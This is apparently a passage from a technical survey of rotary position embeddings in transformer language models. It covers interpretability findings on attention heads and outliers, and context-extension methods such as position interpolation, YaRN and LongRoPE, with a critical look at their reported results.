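So far "positional" has meant that a head's attention map looks like a diagonal line. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it by what happens to one query's scores when the keys of the earlier tokens are shuffled. The head acts positionally on a text if the score at each position stays the same, whichever key is now there. It acts symbolically if each key keeps its score at its new position. A head without position encoding always acts symbolically. A rotary head acts positionally if all the earlier keys are identical.

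A head can do both only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. Urrutia and colleagues also proved a version for heads that only come close:

variance of the scores ≤ A + B,

where A is the average squared change in the score at a fixed position when the keys move, and B is the average squared change in the score of a fixed key. If both are small, the scores are nearly equal and the head doesn't focus on anything.

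To measure this in real models, researchers wrote prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped pairs of statements and compared the average attention to the two places before and after the swap. A head got a high positional score if its attention stayed on the same places, and a high symbolic score if its attention moved with the statements. A rotary head's attention score is a sum over pairs of dimensions, so they could also treat each pair as a small head of its own.

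In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers more symbolic. Slow pairs acted symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The researchers extended the analysis to two Llama and two Qwen models. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means they spread attention evenly. This seems at odds with Gemma 7B, where the fastest pairs pick out the previous token. The method may partly explain the difference, because each statement is about six tokens long and the fastest pair repeats every 6.3 tokens, so averaging over a statement would flatten its wave. The scores also depend on the prompt. Symbolic behavior dominated when the question concerned the first statement, and the balance gradually reversed as the relevant statement moved toward the end. The labels therefore describe how a head behaves on a particular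 text, and their match with rotation speed is a correlation.

To test causation, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny transformers with one layer, one head and a single rotary pair whose speed they set. Each text had 32 tokens and a query. The index task was to return the symbol at a given position, and the retrieval task was to return the number attached to a given symbol. Speeds ranged from zero to one full turn over the text. Index accuracy was poor at the slow end, and retrieval accuracy was poor at the fast end. When the rotation was too slow for the index task, accuracy was worst for answers in the middle of the text. When it was too fast for retrieval, accuracy was worst for answers at the ends.

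In a third task, which required both abilities, the queried symbol appeared at least twice and the model had to return the number attached to its last occurrence. A head with one pair failed, but a head with two pairs, one unrotated and one rotating slowly, succeeded. The unrotated pair can match the symbol, while the other gives a small advantage to nearer copies.

These experiments show that rotation speed can determine what a one-pair head is able to learn, but not that a head with 64 or 128 pairs in a large model does its job because of the pairs in which it scores highly. The fastest rotation tested, 0.19 radians per token, is also much slower than pair 0 in a normal model, which rotates 1 radian per token.

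### Outliers that suppress distant tokens

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that some of the very long vectors in the slow pairs affect where a head attends, so these vectors don't necessarily carry meaning. He averaged each head's queries and keys over all positions and looked for rotary pairs whose average vectors were unusually long. Most of these outliers were in pairs that never complete a turn within the model's context length, L.

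His explanation is that such a pair can keep a head's score from rising again at long distances. Let φ be the angle from the average query to the average key, measured counterclockwise. As the distance m grows, the query turns toward the key and the angle becomes φ − m·ω. If φ is greater than π, the pair's contribution first falls to its lowest value, at an angle of π, and then rises. It is back at its starting value when the angle reaches 2π − φ, after a turn of 2φ − 2π. For the contribution to stay below its starting value throughout the context, two things must therefore hold:

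ω < 2π / L and φ > π + L·ω/2.

Jonasson tested both bounds on three models, counting a pair as an outlier if its average key was longer than 6.

| Model | Outliers | Share of pairs meeting the speed bound | Outliers meeting it | Outliers also meeting the angle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 634 | 31% | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,242 | 28% | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 640 | 28% | 92% | 66% |

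The speed bound fits all three models well. The angle bound fits less closely, although many of the exceptions miss it by less than 0.1 radians. The DeepSeek count is inflated because it includes each rotary key 16 times, once for every query head that shares it.

In one head of Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft, he worked out what such a pair does. Pair 12 contributes about −35 to the dot product at distance zero. Leaving it out raises the scores of the nearest 50 or so tokens by about the same amount, which has no effect after softmax. At longer distances, the other pairs' waves sometimes return close to their starting height, and without pair 12 the head would attend to tokens at those distances. The same pair produces attention sinks. Only two of more than 800 keys, those for the end-of-text marker and the first line break, have a positive dot product with the average query in this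 pair.

Slow pairs can therefore help a head attend by position as well as match content. But Jonasson removed pair 12 only from a sum computed with average vectors, so the effect on the output of removing it from the running model remains untested.

### Removing the largest values

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) intervened on running models. They computed the size of each query and key coordinate over a whole text and called it massive if it exceeded five times the average for its head. Massive values appeared at similar coordinates in many heads, mostly in slowly rotating pairs. They occurred in query and key vectors but not in value vectors, and in models with RoPE but not in GPT-2, OPT or other models without it.

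In the main experiment, they replaced the largest coordinates with an average value while the model processed the prompt, but not while it generated its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with this replacement.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a passkey in filler text | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
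| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Which country a city is in | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Facts about celebrities | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are crucial for using knowledge from the context but much less important for recalling facts learned in training. The first claim is well supported in that the models stopped doing the tasks. But guessing would get about half the film reviews right, so scores of 2% to 11% suggest the models were no longer giving usable answers. Llama's output on these reviews also became highly repetitive. A general breakdown would hurt long mathematical answers more than short factual ones, even if massive values had no special connection with context.

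The control has a weakness too. Replacing the smallest coordinates left accuracy almost unchanged, but it also changed the vectors much less than replacing the largest ones did, so it doesn't show how an equally large change to other coordinates would affect accuracy.

A test with conflicting information is better evidence, because general damage doesn't easily explain the improvement it found. The researchers added a false claim to the prompt, for example that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, and then asked whether New York was still in the United States. Intact Llama and Qwen models scored about 50%, which is chance. Disrupting their massive values raised their scores clearly above chance, apparently because the false claim influenced them less.

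The claim that RoPE causes massive values rests mostly on comparisons between model families that also differ in many other ways. *Massive Activations in DroPE* (Africa, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between Llama-2-7B and a version of it from which other researchers had removed RoPE before training it a little further. The version without RoPE had 39% fewer massive values in its queries. Disrupting the largest values reduced passkey retrieval from 100% to zero in the original model. Removing RoPE had already lowered retrieval to 60%, but the disruption did not lower it further. This suggests that a model can retrieve information from context without relying on massive values, though the test used only 20 passkeys.

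None of these interventions isolates what the slow pairs compute. Overwriting a large coordinate could destroy a match on content, an attention sink, or the suppression of distant tokens that Jonasson describes, and losing any of these might explain the drop in accuracy.

### Recognizing head types from the weights

In the construction of a previous-token head, the keys are queries turned by one step, so the QK matrix contains a rotation, and rotations have complex eigenvalues. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, measured how much of the total size of a head's eigenvalues is imaginary, using W_Q^T W_K alone. In each of seven models, Li ranked the five strongest previous-token heads by this measure against all the model's other heads. The median head ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the three models with RoPE, and between the 14th and 26th in the three with learned position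 vectors and the one with ALiBi.

The separation is perfect, but with seven models the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. Previous-token heads under RoPE are no more rotational than random matrices. They stand out because training makes most other heads less rotational. The measure can distinguish groups of heads, but it doesn't predict which of the confirmed previous-token heads is strongest.

Li followed this with an intervention, deleting the sine term from each rotary pair's contribution to the score. A token one step ahead then gets the same score as an identical token one step back. The construction shows why this matters:

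cos((m − 1)·ω) = cos ω · cos(m·ω) + sin ω · sin(m·ω).

Without the second term, a fast pair's contribution peaks at the current token instead of the previous one. When Li deleted the sine terms in one previous-token head of each RoPE model, induction disappeared, as expected if the later induction head depends on that head's output. Small two-layer models trained with a penalty on the same terms still learned the task, but later. The heads that ordinary training produces therefore depend on the rotation, but a model trained without it can learn another solution.

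Bento's measure ρ, by contrast, identifies induction heads by how little rotation affects their QK matrices. Bento also tried using ρ to choose which heads to change with YaRN, a method that extends a model's context by slowing some of the rotations. Applying YaRN to every head of Mistral-7B raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. Changing half as many heads should do less damage in any case, and Bento gives no figure for a random half, so this doesn't yet show that ρ selects the right heads.

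### Learning a speed for each head

Heads that do different jobs might benefit from different rotation speeds. In a toy task, Wang and colleagues trained a single head to report whether a marked token lay inside a window of a given width. The head used only a narrow band of coordinate pairs, and wider windows required slower pairs. With standard RoPE, the head left most of its coordinates unused.

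AdaRoPE learns every rotation speed separately for each head, or for each group of heads that shares keys. Each head also learns a factor that multiplies its scores and can grow with text length, so that one head can keep its attention on a single token while another spreads it widely. These additions make up about 0.001% of a model's parameters.

Across the four models trained from scratch, AdaRoPE improved average accuracy over RoPE by 0.91 percentage points and lowered training loss by 0.016 nats. Partial rotation is simpler and achieves much of the same reduction in loss. In three of the models, its loss was within 0.003 nats of AdaRoPE's. The losses for the fourth, the 430-million-parameter Llama design, were as follows.

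| Version | Training loss |
|---|---|
| RoPE | 2.692 |
| Partial rotation | 2.686 |
| AdaRoPE with one set of speeds for all heads | 2.685 |
| AdaRoPE without learned score factors | 2.683 |
| Full AdaRoPE | 2.663 |

Most of the improvement appears only when each head has its own score factor as well as its own learned rotation speeds.

The effect is larger when an existing model has to handle longer texts. Wang and colleagues froze all the original weights of Llama-3-8B and trained only the speeds and score factors, on 100 long samples. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the model scored 51.87 at 64,000 tokens, eight times its original context, compared with 12.80 for YaRN. YaRN had no such training, so part of this gap may come from the samples. In a comparison on SmolLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, both versions had the same training. The model scored 15.83 at 64,000 tokens with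 separate speeds for each head, compared with 10.70 with shared speeds.

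## Extending the context by rescaling rotations

RoPE can rotate a query or key for any position, so a model will accept texts longer than those in its training, but it usually performs very badly on them. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and at that length its perplexity on books is 7.20. At 4,096 tokens its perplexity exceeds 1,000, about as bad as an untrained model's, as Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) report in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. The model also fails to use nearby text at these later positions. For a question at position 3,000, it can't use evidence at position 2,900, although it handled distances of 100 tokens throughout training.

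Context extension methods fix this in an existing model with little or no further training. Most change only how fast the pairs rotate.

### Angles outside the training range

Take a head with 64 pairs and a base of 10,000. Its training texts had L = 4,096 tokens, as in Llama 2, and the aim is to read 32,768 tokens, so the extension factor s is 8. Over L tokens, pair n completes

r_n = L·ω_n / 2π turns.

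That is 652 turns for pair 0, just over one for pair 45, 0.87 for pair 46 and 0.075 (27 degrees) for pair 63. Only the first 46 pairs pass through every angle during training, so longer texts turn the other 18 to angles the model was not trained on.

If a query and a key line up in pair 63, for instance, that pair contributes between 0.89 and 1 times its maximum at every distance in training. At about 13,600 tokens the contribution drops to zero, and at 32,768 tokens it is −0.80 times the maximum, so the match lowers the attention score instead of raising it.

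Only distant tokens produce new angles, but softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all tokens. If a few distant keys score too high, they take attention away from a key 100 tokens back, which would explain the failure at position 2,900.

Chen and colleagues showed how large such scores can get by fitting curves of the form RoPE allows to random points between 0 and 2,048 tokens. The curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. A trained model's queries and keys are not fitted to random points, so this shows that RoPE permits such large scores, not that a given head produces them.

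### Position interpolation

The simplest repair is to squeeze the positions. Position interpolation replaces position p by p/s, which is the same as slowing every pair by the same factor:

ω'_n = ω_n / s.

In the example, token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 had before, and every pair stays within its trained range. A developer known as kaiokendev published the same idea in a blog post shortly before Chen and colleagues released their paper.

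Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B with positions squeezed fourfold had a perplexity of 16.10 at 8,192 tokens. This fell to 7.12 after 200 training steps and 6.95 after 1,000, better than the original model at 2,048 tokens. A version extended to 32,768 tokens reached 6.77. Chen and colleagues also ran a passkey test, in which the model has to find a five-digit number in filler text. Fine-tuning on long texts without squeezing the positions raised the usable distance only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps. The models with squeezed positions reached their full target length after 200 steps, though a distance counted as usable if the model found the number in as few as 20% of attempts.

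They also derived a bound on interpolated scores that is about 600 times smaller than the bound on extrapolated ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the first bound limits how far a score can deviate from a straight line between its values at neighboring whole-number distances, while the second limits the size of the score.

Interpolation damages the fast pairs, which didn't need to be slowed. Pair 0 used to turn by 1 radian per token and now turns by 1/8 radian, so neighboring tokens look much more alike. In the previous-token head constructed earlier, the keys contain a turn that offsets a distance of one token at the original speeds. At an eighth of those speeds, the same turn offsets eight tokens, so the head would attend eight tokens back until fine-tuning corrected it.

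Some of the damage remains after fine-tuning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA 7B scored 76.1% originally and 64.7% after extension to 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ requires close attention to word order.

### Raising the base

Also in 2023, a developer posting on Reddit as bloc97 proposed slowing the slow pairs while leaving the fastest alone. The name, "NTK-aware" scaling, refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to that theory, networks struggle to learn fine detail when their inputs lack high-frequency components, and position interpolation removes exactly those. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, wrote up the method, which only changes the base:

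B' = B · s^(h/(h−1)), and therefore ω'_n = ω_n · s^(−n/(h−1)).

With this exponent, pair 0 keeps its speed and the last pair slows down by a factor of exactly s. In the example, the new base is 10,000 × 8^(64/63), or about 82,700. Pair 21 turns at half its old speed, pair 42 at a quarter and pair 63 at an eighth.

All 18 pairs that never completed a turn in training need to be slowed eightfold, but only the last one is. Pair 55 turned by up to 86 degrees in training but reaches 112 degrees at 32,768 tokens. Pair 46 is slowed by a factor of only 4.6 and leaves its trained range at about 18,700 tokens, so the extension falls well short of its target.

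Measurements on LLaMA 7B fit this arithmetic. With a training length of 2,048 and s = 8, the first new angle should appear at about 7,900 tokens instead of 16,384. Without fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.24 at 8,192 tokens and more than 10 at 16,384. Users have to set s higher than the extension they want, and usually have to find the right value by trial.

### NTK-by-parts and YaRN

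The number of turns r_n indicates which pairs need slowing, and NTK-by-parts scaling uses it directly. Pairs that completed many turns keep their speed. Pairs that completed less than one turn slow down by the full factor s, as in position interpolation. The rest get a mixture:

ω'_n = (1 − γ)·ω_n/s + γ·ω_n,

where γ is 0 if r_n is below a lower threshold α, 1 if it is above an upper threshold β, and (r_n − α)/(β − α) in between. For LLaMA models, Peng and colleagues found that α = 1 and β = 32 worked well.

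In the example, pairs 0 to 20 stay unchanged, pairs 46 to 63 slow down eightfold, and pairs 21 to 45 slow down by factors in between. The table shows the factor by which each method slows some of the pairs.

| Pair | Turns in training | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 36.7 | 8 | 1.94 | 1 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 8 | 2.69 | 2.92 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 8 | 3.74 | 6.45 |
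| 46 | 0.87 | 8 | 4.56 | 8 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

By-parts scaling prevents new angles and keeps the fastest rotations, but it doesn't correct for attention being spread over more tokens in a longer context. Suppose one key scores 8 and all the others score 0. That key gets 42% of the attention among 4,096 tokens, but 8% among 32,768.

YaRN (short for "yet another RoPE extension method") combines by-parts scaling with a correction for this. It multiplies queries and keys each by

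0.1·ln(s) + 1.

For s = 8 this is about 1.21, so the scores grow by a factor of about 1.46 and softmax becomes sharper. The key in the example then gets 78% of the attention, more than it had in the short text. The correction can overshoot like this because Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to the values that gave the lowest perplexity in four LLaMA models, rather than deriving it from a count of tokens. In a test on 896 documents, the best value was mostly the same across documents and positions. The correction adds no computation at run time, because the software can build it into the stored table of sines and cosines.

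Peng and colleagues compared the four methods on LLaMA 7B, with its context extended from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. They measured perplexity on mathematical papers, where the original model scored 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | No fine-tuning, 2,048 tokens | No fine-tuning, 32,768 tokens | After 400 steps, 2,048 tokens | After 400 steps, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
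| NTK-aware | 5.23 | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 | over 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

The sharpness correction makes a large difference without fine-tuning but almost none at 32,768 tokens after 400 steps of fine-tuning, presumably because the model can learn to sharpen its attention. NTK-aware scaling still fails at full length after fine-tuning, as expected from the gap among its slow pairs.

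Scores on short tasks fell under every method. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, the fine-tuned models scored 32.7% with by-parts scaling, 30.0% with YaRN and 25.9% with position interpolation, compared with 35.7% for the original. The losses were smaller in Llama 2 7B, where YaRN lowered the score from 43.8% to 42.5% with the context extended to 64,000 tokens and to 41.7% with 128,000.

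YaRN also required little compute. Extending LLaMA 7B to 32,000 tokens took 128 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor, and extending Llama 2 7B to 128,000 tokens took 384 hours. Peng and colleagues list 640 hours for a 16,000-token model with position interpolation and 6,400 hours for Code Llama, Meta's programming model, which used a larger base and worked up to about 100,000 tokens. These projects differed in data and aims, so the figures give only a rough idea of the savings.

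All of these methods slow the rotations even when the text is short. Dynamic scaling avoids this by recomputing s from the current length ℓ, as s = max(1, ℓ/L), so a text within the original limit L gets the original rotations. This conflicts with storing rotated keys in the KV cache, because every change in s changes the correct rotation of every old key. The software therefore has to store keys unrotated and rotate them at each step.

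### Searching for a factor for each pair

The thresholds in YaRN come from experiments on one family of models. *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced such rules with a search. Each pair gets its own slowdown factor, from 1 to 1.25·s in steps of 0.01. For a fourfold extension of a 64-pair head, this allows about 10^167 combinations. The search starts from the settings of position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, and random variations on them. In each round it measures the model's perplexity on a few long texts, keeps the best settings, and mixes and alters them to produce new ones. It accepts only settings in which slower pairs never get smaller factors than faster ones.

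The search can also leave the first few tokens at their original angles, because these tokens often serve as attention sinks. The benefit is small. With position interpolation to 16,384 tokens, exempting the first 16 tokens lowered perplexity from 20.49 to 19.64, while exempting 256 raised it to 34.65. The increase may occur because some exempt tokens have the same angles as squeezed ones. At s = 4, the token at position 256 gets the angles of position 64, which an exempt token already has.

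Ding and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B at 16,384 tokens without fine-tuning. On books, perplexity was 11.34 with searched factors, 20.49 with position interpolation and 87.89 with YaRN. On mathematical papers, it was 3.13 with searched factors and 3.25 with YaRN, so YaRN's success without fine-tuning depends heavily on the kind of text. The search used perplexity on books as its guide, which gave the searched factors an advantage on books. After fine-tuning, most of the differences disappeared. At 64,000 tokens on mathematical papers, perplexity was 2.44 with position interpolation, 2.42 with YaRN and 2.36 with searched factors.

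The search was mainly used to extend the context much further. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 400 steps with factors for 128,000 tokens and 600 more with factors for 256,000. They then searched for factors that would extend the context another eightfold, to about 2.1 million tokens, and applied them without more training. The model found a passkey in at least nine of ten attempts at every length tested. But its perplexity on books rose from 6.17 at 256,000 tokens to 7.08 at 2.1 million, so the additional text made its predictions worse. Such strong scaling also crowds the positions in short texts together, so the model switches to a separate set of factors for texts under 8,000 tokens.

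Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LongRoPE2*, the successor method, that the slow pairs get even less training than their number of turns suggests. As Li explains, few training texts contain real connections between distant tokens, so the model learns to use a narrower range of angles than these pairs pass through. Pairs that completed slightly more than one turn may therefore also need the full slowdown. LongRoPE2 searches for the cutoff for the full slowdown together with the rescaling factors. It guides the search with perplexity measured on retrieving planted facts, because average perplexity depends mostly on nearby text. Its fine-tuning uses the original rotations for short texts and the rescaled ones for long texts.

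Another option is to remove the slow rotations, if they cause the trouble, since dividing their speeds by an ever larger s brings them toward zero anyway. *CoPE* gradually fades out the rotations that never completed a turn, because an abrupt cutoff introduces its own distortions. *LeRoPE* (2026) cites evidence that models can lose their slowest rotations after training with little harm, which fits the small gains from partial rotation described earlier.

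### Rescaling as a change of number system

*MrRoPE* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats several of these methods as versions of one operation. It compares the pairs to the digits of a number, with fast pairs as the low digits and slow pairs as the high ones. A decimal counter that has only run up to 4,096 has never shown a thousands digit above 4. It can count further without new leading digits by letting the lower digits run higher before they carry over, so the leading digit changes more slowly.

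In this scheme, each digit has an enlargement factor λ, and pair n slows down by the product of the factors of all faster pairs. NTK-aware scaling uses the same factor for every digit, λ = s^(1/(h−1)). By-parts scaling enlarges only the middle digits. Position interpolation doesn't fit the scheme because it slows pair 0, which has no faster pairs and so can't slow down. Tian and colleagues concede this in an appendix, although their introduction lists position interpolation among the methods they unify.

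The slowdown can be distributed among the middle pairs in different ways. These pairs have all completed at least one turn, so none needs slowing to avoid new angles. MrRoPE-Pro, the more successful of two new variants, starts with factors close to 1 and increases them toward the slow end, so it keeps more of the moderately fast rotations close to their original speeds than YaRN does. In the 64-pair example, it slows pair 30 by a factor of 1.39, where YaRN uses 2.92, and pair 40 by 3.47, where YaRN uses 6.45.

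Tian and colleagues tested this without fine-tuning on the long-context tests in RULER. The table gives scores for models extended to 128,000 tokens.

| Model and original context | Method | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 8,000 | YaRN | 92.7 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, 8,000 | MrRoPE-Pro | 94.3 | 91.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, 32,000 | YaRN | 75.6 | 63.2 | 50.1 |
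| Qwen 2.5 3B, 32,000 | MrRoPE-Pro | 78.5 | 70.4 | 53.2 |

On a second set of tests, with 100 questions per task, Llama 3 retrieved 27% of stored values with MrRoPE-Pro and 9% with YaRN. On questions about dialogue, it scored 22% with MrRoPE-Pro and 10% with YaRN. The other four tasks showed little or no difference. Fine-tuning shrank the gaps between earlier methods, so it may also shrink the gap between these two.

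With YaRN's usual thresholds, its factors for the middle pairs decrease toward the slow end when s is below 32, which is the opposite of MrRoPE-Pro. At s = 32, the value used for the 128,000-token Llama 2 models, the factors are all equal, and above 32 they increase. The paper's proof that they always decrease is therefore wrong for s of 32 or more, but its experiments used s = 16 and s = 4, so their results are unaffected.

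### Attention patterns after rescaling

Based on the arithmetic of angles, rescaling should bring a model's attention back to its normal pattern. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024). They averaged the model's attention over all heads and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the average differed from that of a reference model. For texts of 2,048 tokens the reference was the original Llama 2, and for texts of 8,192 tokens it was Llama 3, which had trained at that length.

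| Text length | Position interpolation | YaRN | Larger base | Plain RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 8,192 tokens | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 2.57 |

This divergence can't exceed 1, so the published figures must have been multiplied by some factor, and only comparisons between them are meaningful. Within the original context length, YaRN and a larger base hardly change the average attention pattern, while position interpolation changes it noticeably, as expected, because it slows the fast-rotating pairs. Beyond that length, all three methods produce patterns closer to Llama 3's than plain RoPE does. But Llama 3 also differs from Llama 2 in its training data and its base, and an average over all heads can hide large changes in a few of them.

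Zhong and colleagues then hid a sentence in long documents and asked the models to recall it. All three methods beat plain RoPE but failed more often as the documents grew. The failures tended to occur at lengths and positions where attention had high entropy, meaning the model spread it over many tokens. The high entropy could cause the failures, or it could be a symptom of them, because a model that can't find the sentence has nowhere to concentrate its attention.

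A training experiment somewhat supports the first interpretation. Two models with a larger base were trained on the same number of tokens, one in texts of 4,096 tokens and the other in texts of 32,768. The model trained on longer texts had much lower entropy on long documents and found the hidden sentence more often, while the other hardly improved. But longer training texts probably changed more than entropy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

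The hidden-sentence test matters because perplexity alone can understate or overstate how well a model uses a long context. Peng and colleagues found that Code Llama 13B could still retrieve a passkey at 128,000 tokens, although its perplexity had begun to rise. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports the opposite problem in an arithmetic task. At 8,192 tokens, position interpolation lowered Llama 2 7B's perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but low perplexity did not guarantee correct long-range arithmetic. A model can give fairly high probability to plausible nearby tokens without locating the one number the answer requires.

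### Larger bases and long-text training

Developers of current open models usually raise the base much further than the NTK-aware formula suggests, then train on long texts so that the model adapts. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) showed that Llama 2, with a base above 600,000, could handle more than 100,000 tokens after fine-tuning on texts of only 4,096 tokens. Each base had a clear length limit, beyond which performance dropped sharply. A formula from that paper, which Li reproduces, estimates the base needed for a given length. For the 64-pair example it gives about 192,000, compared with 82,700 from the NTK-aware formula. According to *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), a base that is too small can leave perplexity low while the model loses its ability to retrieve distant information.

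The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a typical procedure. The developers first trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens with a base of 50,000, then raised the base to 1,000,000 and moved to a 32,000-token context for about the last 9% of training steps. Half the data in this stage were still texts shorter than 4,096 tokens. Training ran 40% slower at the longer length, which is a good reason to leave the longer context until the end.

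*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects similar details for other models, and the amount of long-text training varies widely. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, followed by 60 billion at a length of 32,000 and 60 billion at 128,000. The largest Llama 3 model used 800 billion tokens for its long-context stage. Qwen3 used hundreds of billions, three-quarters of them in texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. SmolLM2, a much smaller model, used 75 billion tokens to extend its context from 2,000 to 8,000, and 60% of that data came from its previous training mixture. Mixing in such data should help preserve performance on short texts, which every rescaling method can harm.

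A larger base also makes rescaling useful again later, because more pairs will rotate to new angles once a text exceeds the training length. Of 64 pairs, only four fail to complete a turn within 32,768 tokens when the base is 10,000, but 24 fail when it is 1,000,000.

Qwen3 combines all three steps. According to Li's survey of published configurations, it has a base of 1,000,000, handles 32,000 tokens after its long-text training, and reaches 131,000 with YaRN at s = 4. Qwen3.6 has a base of 10,000,000 and rotates only part of each head's coordinates. It handles 262,000 tokens without rescaling and about a million with YaRN. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, uses LongRoPE for its 128,000-token version. Because developers choose the base, the data and the rescaling method together, we can't tell from these configurations how much each contributes to performance on long texts.

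## Why rotary attention fails at long range

Rescaling keeps rotations within the range of angles covered in training, but new angles can't be the whole problem. If the base is small enough, every pair completes a full turn during training, so a longer text can't produce a new angle. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* found that models with too small a base still fail to retrieve distant information. Another explanation is that a head's attention score has to separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones and each position from the next, using the same rotating pairs for both.

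### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Wu and colleagues give the example of a query for "country" and two keys, "France" and "chair". Before any rotation, "France" scores higher. Now put both keys at the same distance m and take the difference between their scores:

D(m) = S_France(m) − S_chair(m).

Semantic reversal occurs at every distance m where D(m) is negative. The vectors are unchanged, but the rotation gives "chair" the higher attention score. In a context of M tokens, the reversal rate is the share of distances from 0 to M − 1 at which D(m) is negative.

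Positional insensitivity concerns a single key. It occurs when moving the key by one token changes its score by less than a chosen threshold ζ, relative to the size of the waves that make up the score:

g(m) = |S(m+1) − S(m)| / U < ζ, where U = √(Σ |z_n|²).

This matters, for example, when a model has to name the list item just before a given one. Dividing by U makes heads comparable, but softmax depends on the raw change in score, so a head with long vectors may separate two positions even if g is small.

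The two-pair head from earlier, with speeds of 1 and 0.01 radians per token, shows why a remedy for one failure worsens the other. Suppose its comparison of "France" and "chair" is

D(m) = f·cos(m) + cos(0.01m),

where f sets the strength of the fast pair. The table covers a context of 100 tokens and applies g to D itself.

| Strength of fast pair, f | Fast pair's share of the norm, f/U | Distances where "chair" wins | Average response to a one-token move |
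|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 16% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 36% | 0.55 |

A fast pair strong enough to distinguish neighboring positions often reverses the preference for "France", which a weaker pair would preserve. Slowing the fast pair would also make neighboring positions harder to distinguish, so YaRN leaves the fastest rotations unchanged.

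At f = 0.5 the head seems to do both jobs, but only because the text is short. After 157 tokens the slow pair has made a quarter turn and starts to favor "chair". Over a span of 314 tokens, "chair" scores higher at about half of all distances for every f in the table.

### A length limit for one comparison

Wu and colleagues turn this tradeoff into a theorem for heads with any number of pairs. They count pair n as fast in a context of M tokens if it turns far enough:

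M·ω_n ≥ Γ, where Γ = 4π / ((1 − ρ)·ε).

Here ρ = B^(−1/h) is the ratio between the speeds of neighboring pairs, and ε is an error tolerance below 1/2.

1. Over many turns, a cosine averages zero and its square averages one half. Let U_H be the norm of the fast pairs alone, calculated in the same way as U. Across all distances, the fast part of the score has a mean within ε·U_H of zero and a variance within ε·U_H² of U_H²/2. This holds for any fixed query and keys, however unevenly they use the pairs.
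2. Slow pairs barely change between neighboring positions. For the response to reach ζ anywhere in the context, the fast share r = U_H/U must be at least (ζ − Γ√h/M) / R, where R = √(Σ |exp(i·ω_n) − 1|²) is a fixed number for the head. This minimum rises with M.
3. A larger fast share means larger fluctuations around the average preference. If D is roughly Gaussian over the distances, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reversal rate is about Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A lower bound on this rate rises with r.
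4. As M grows, more pairs count as fast, so fewer are left to hold the preference steady. At some length the lower bound passes any tolerated reversal rate δ that is small enough for the theorem to apply.

Beyond that length, either the comparison reverses at more than a fraction δ of distances, or a one-token shift always changes it by less than ζ.

The theorem covers one comparison between two keys, for one query in one head. It requires that every pair rotates, that the speeds follow the standard geometric series, and that the Gaussian estimate is close enough at each length considered. It also holds the query and key vectors fixed as the context grows and gives all distances equal weight. It does not account for softmax or later layers, and it does not guarantee that a comparison works below the limit.

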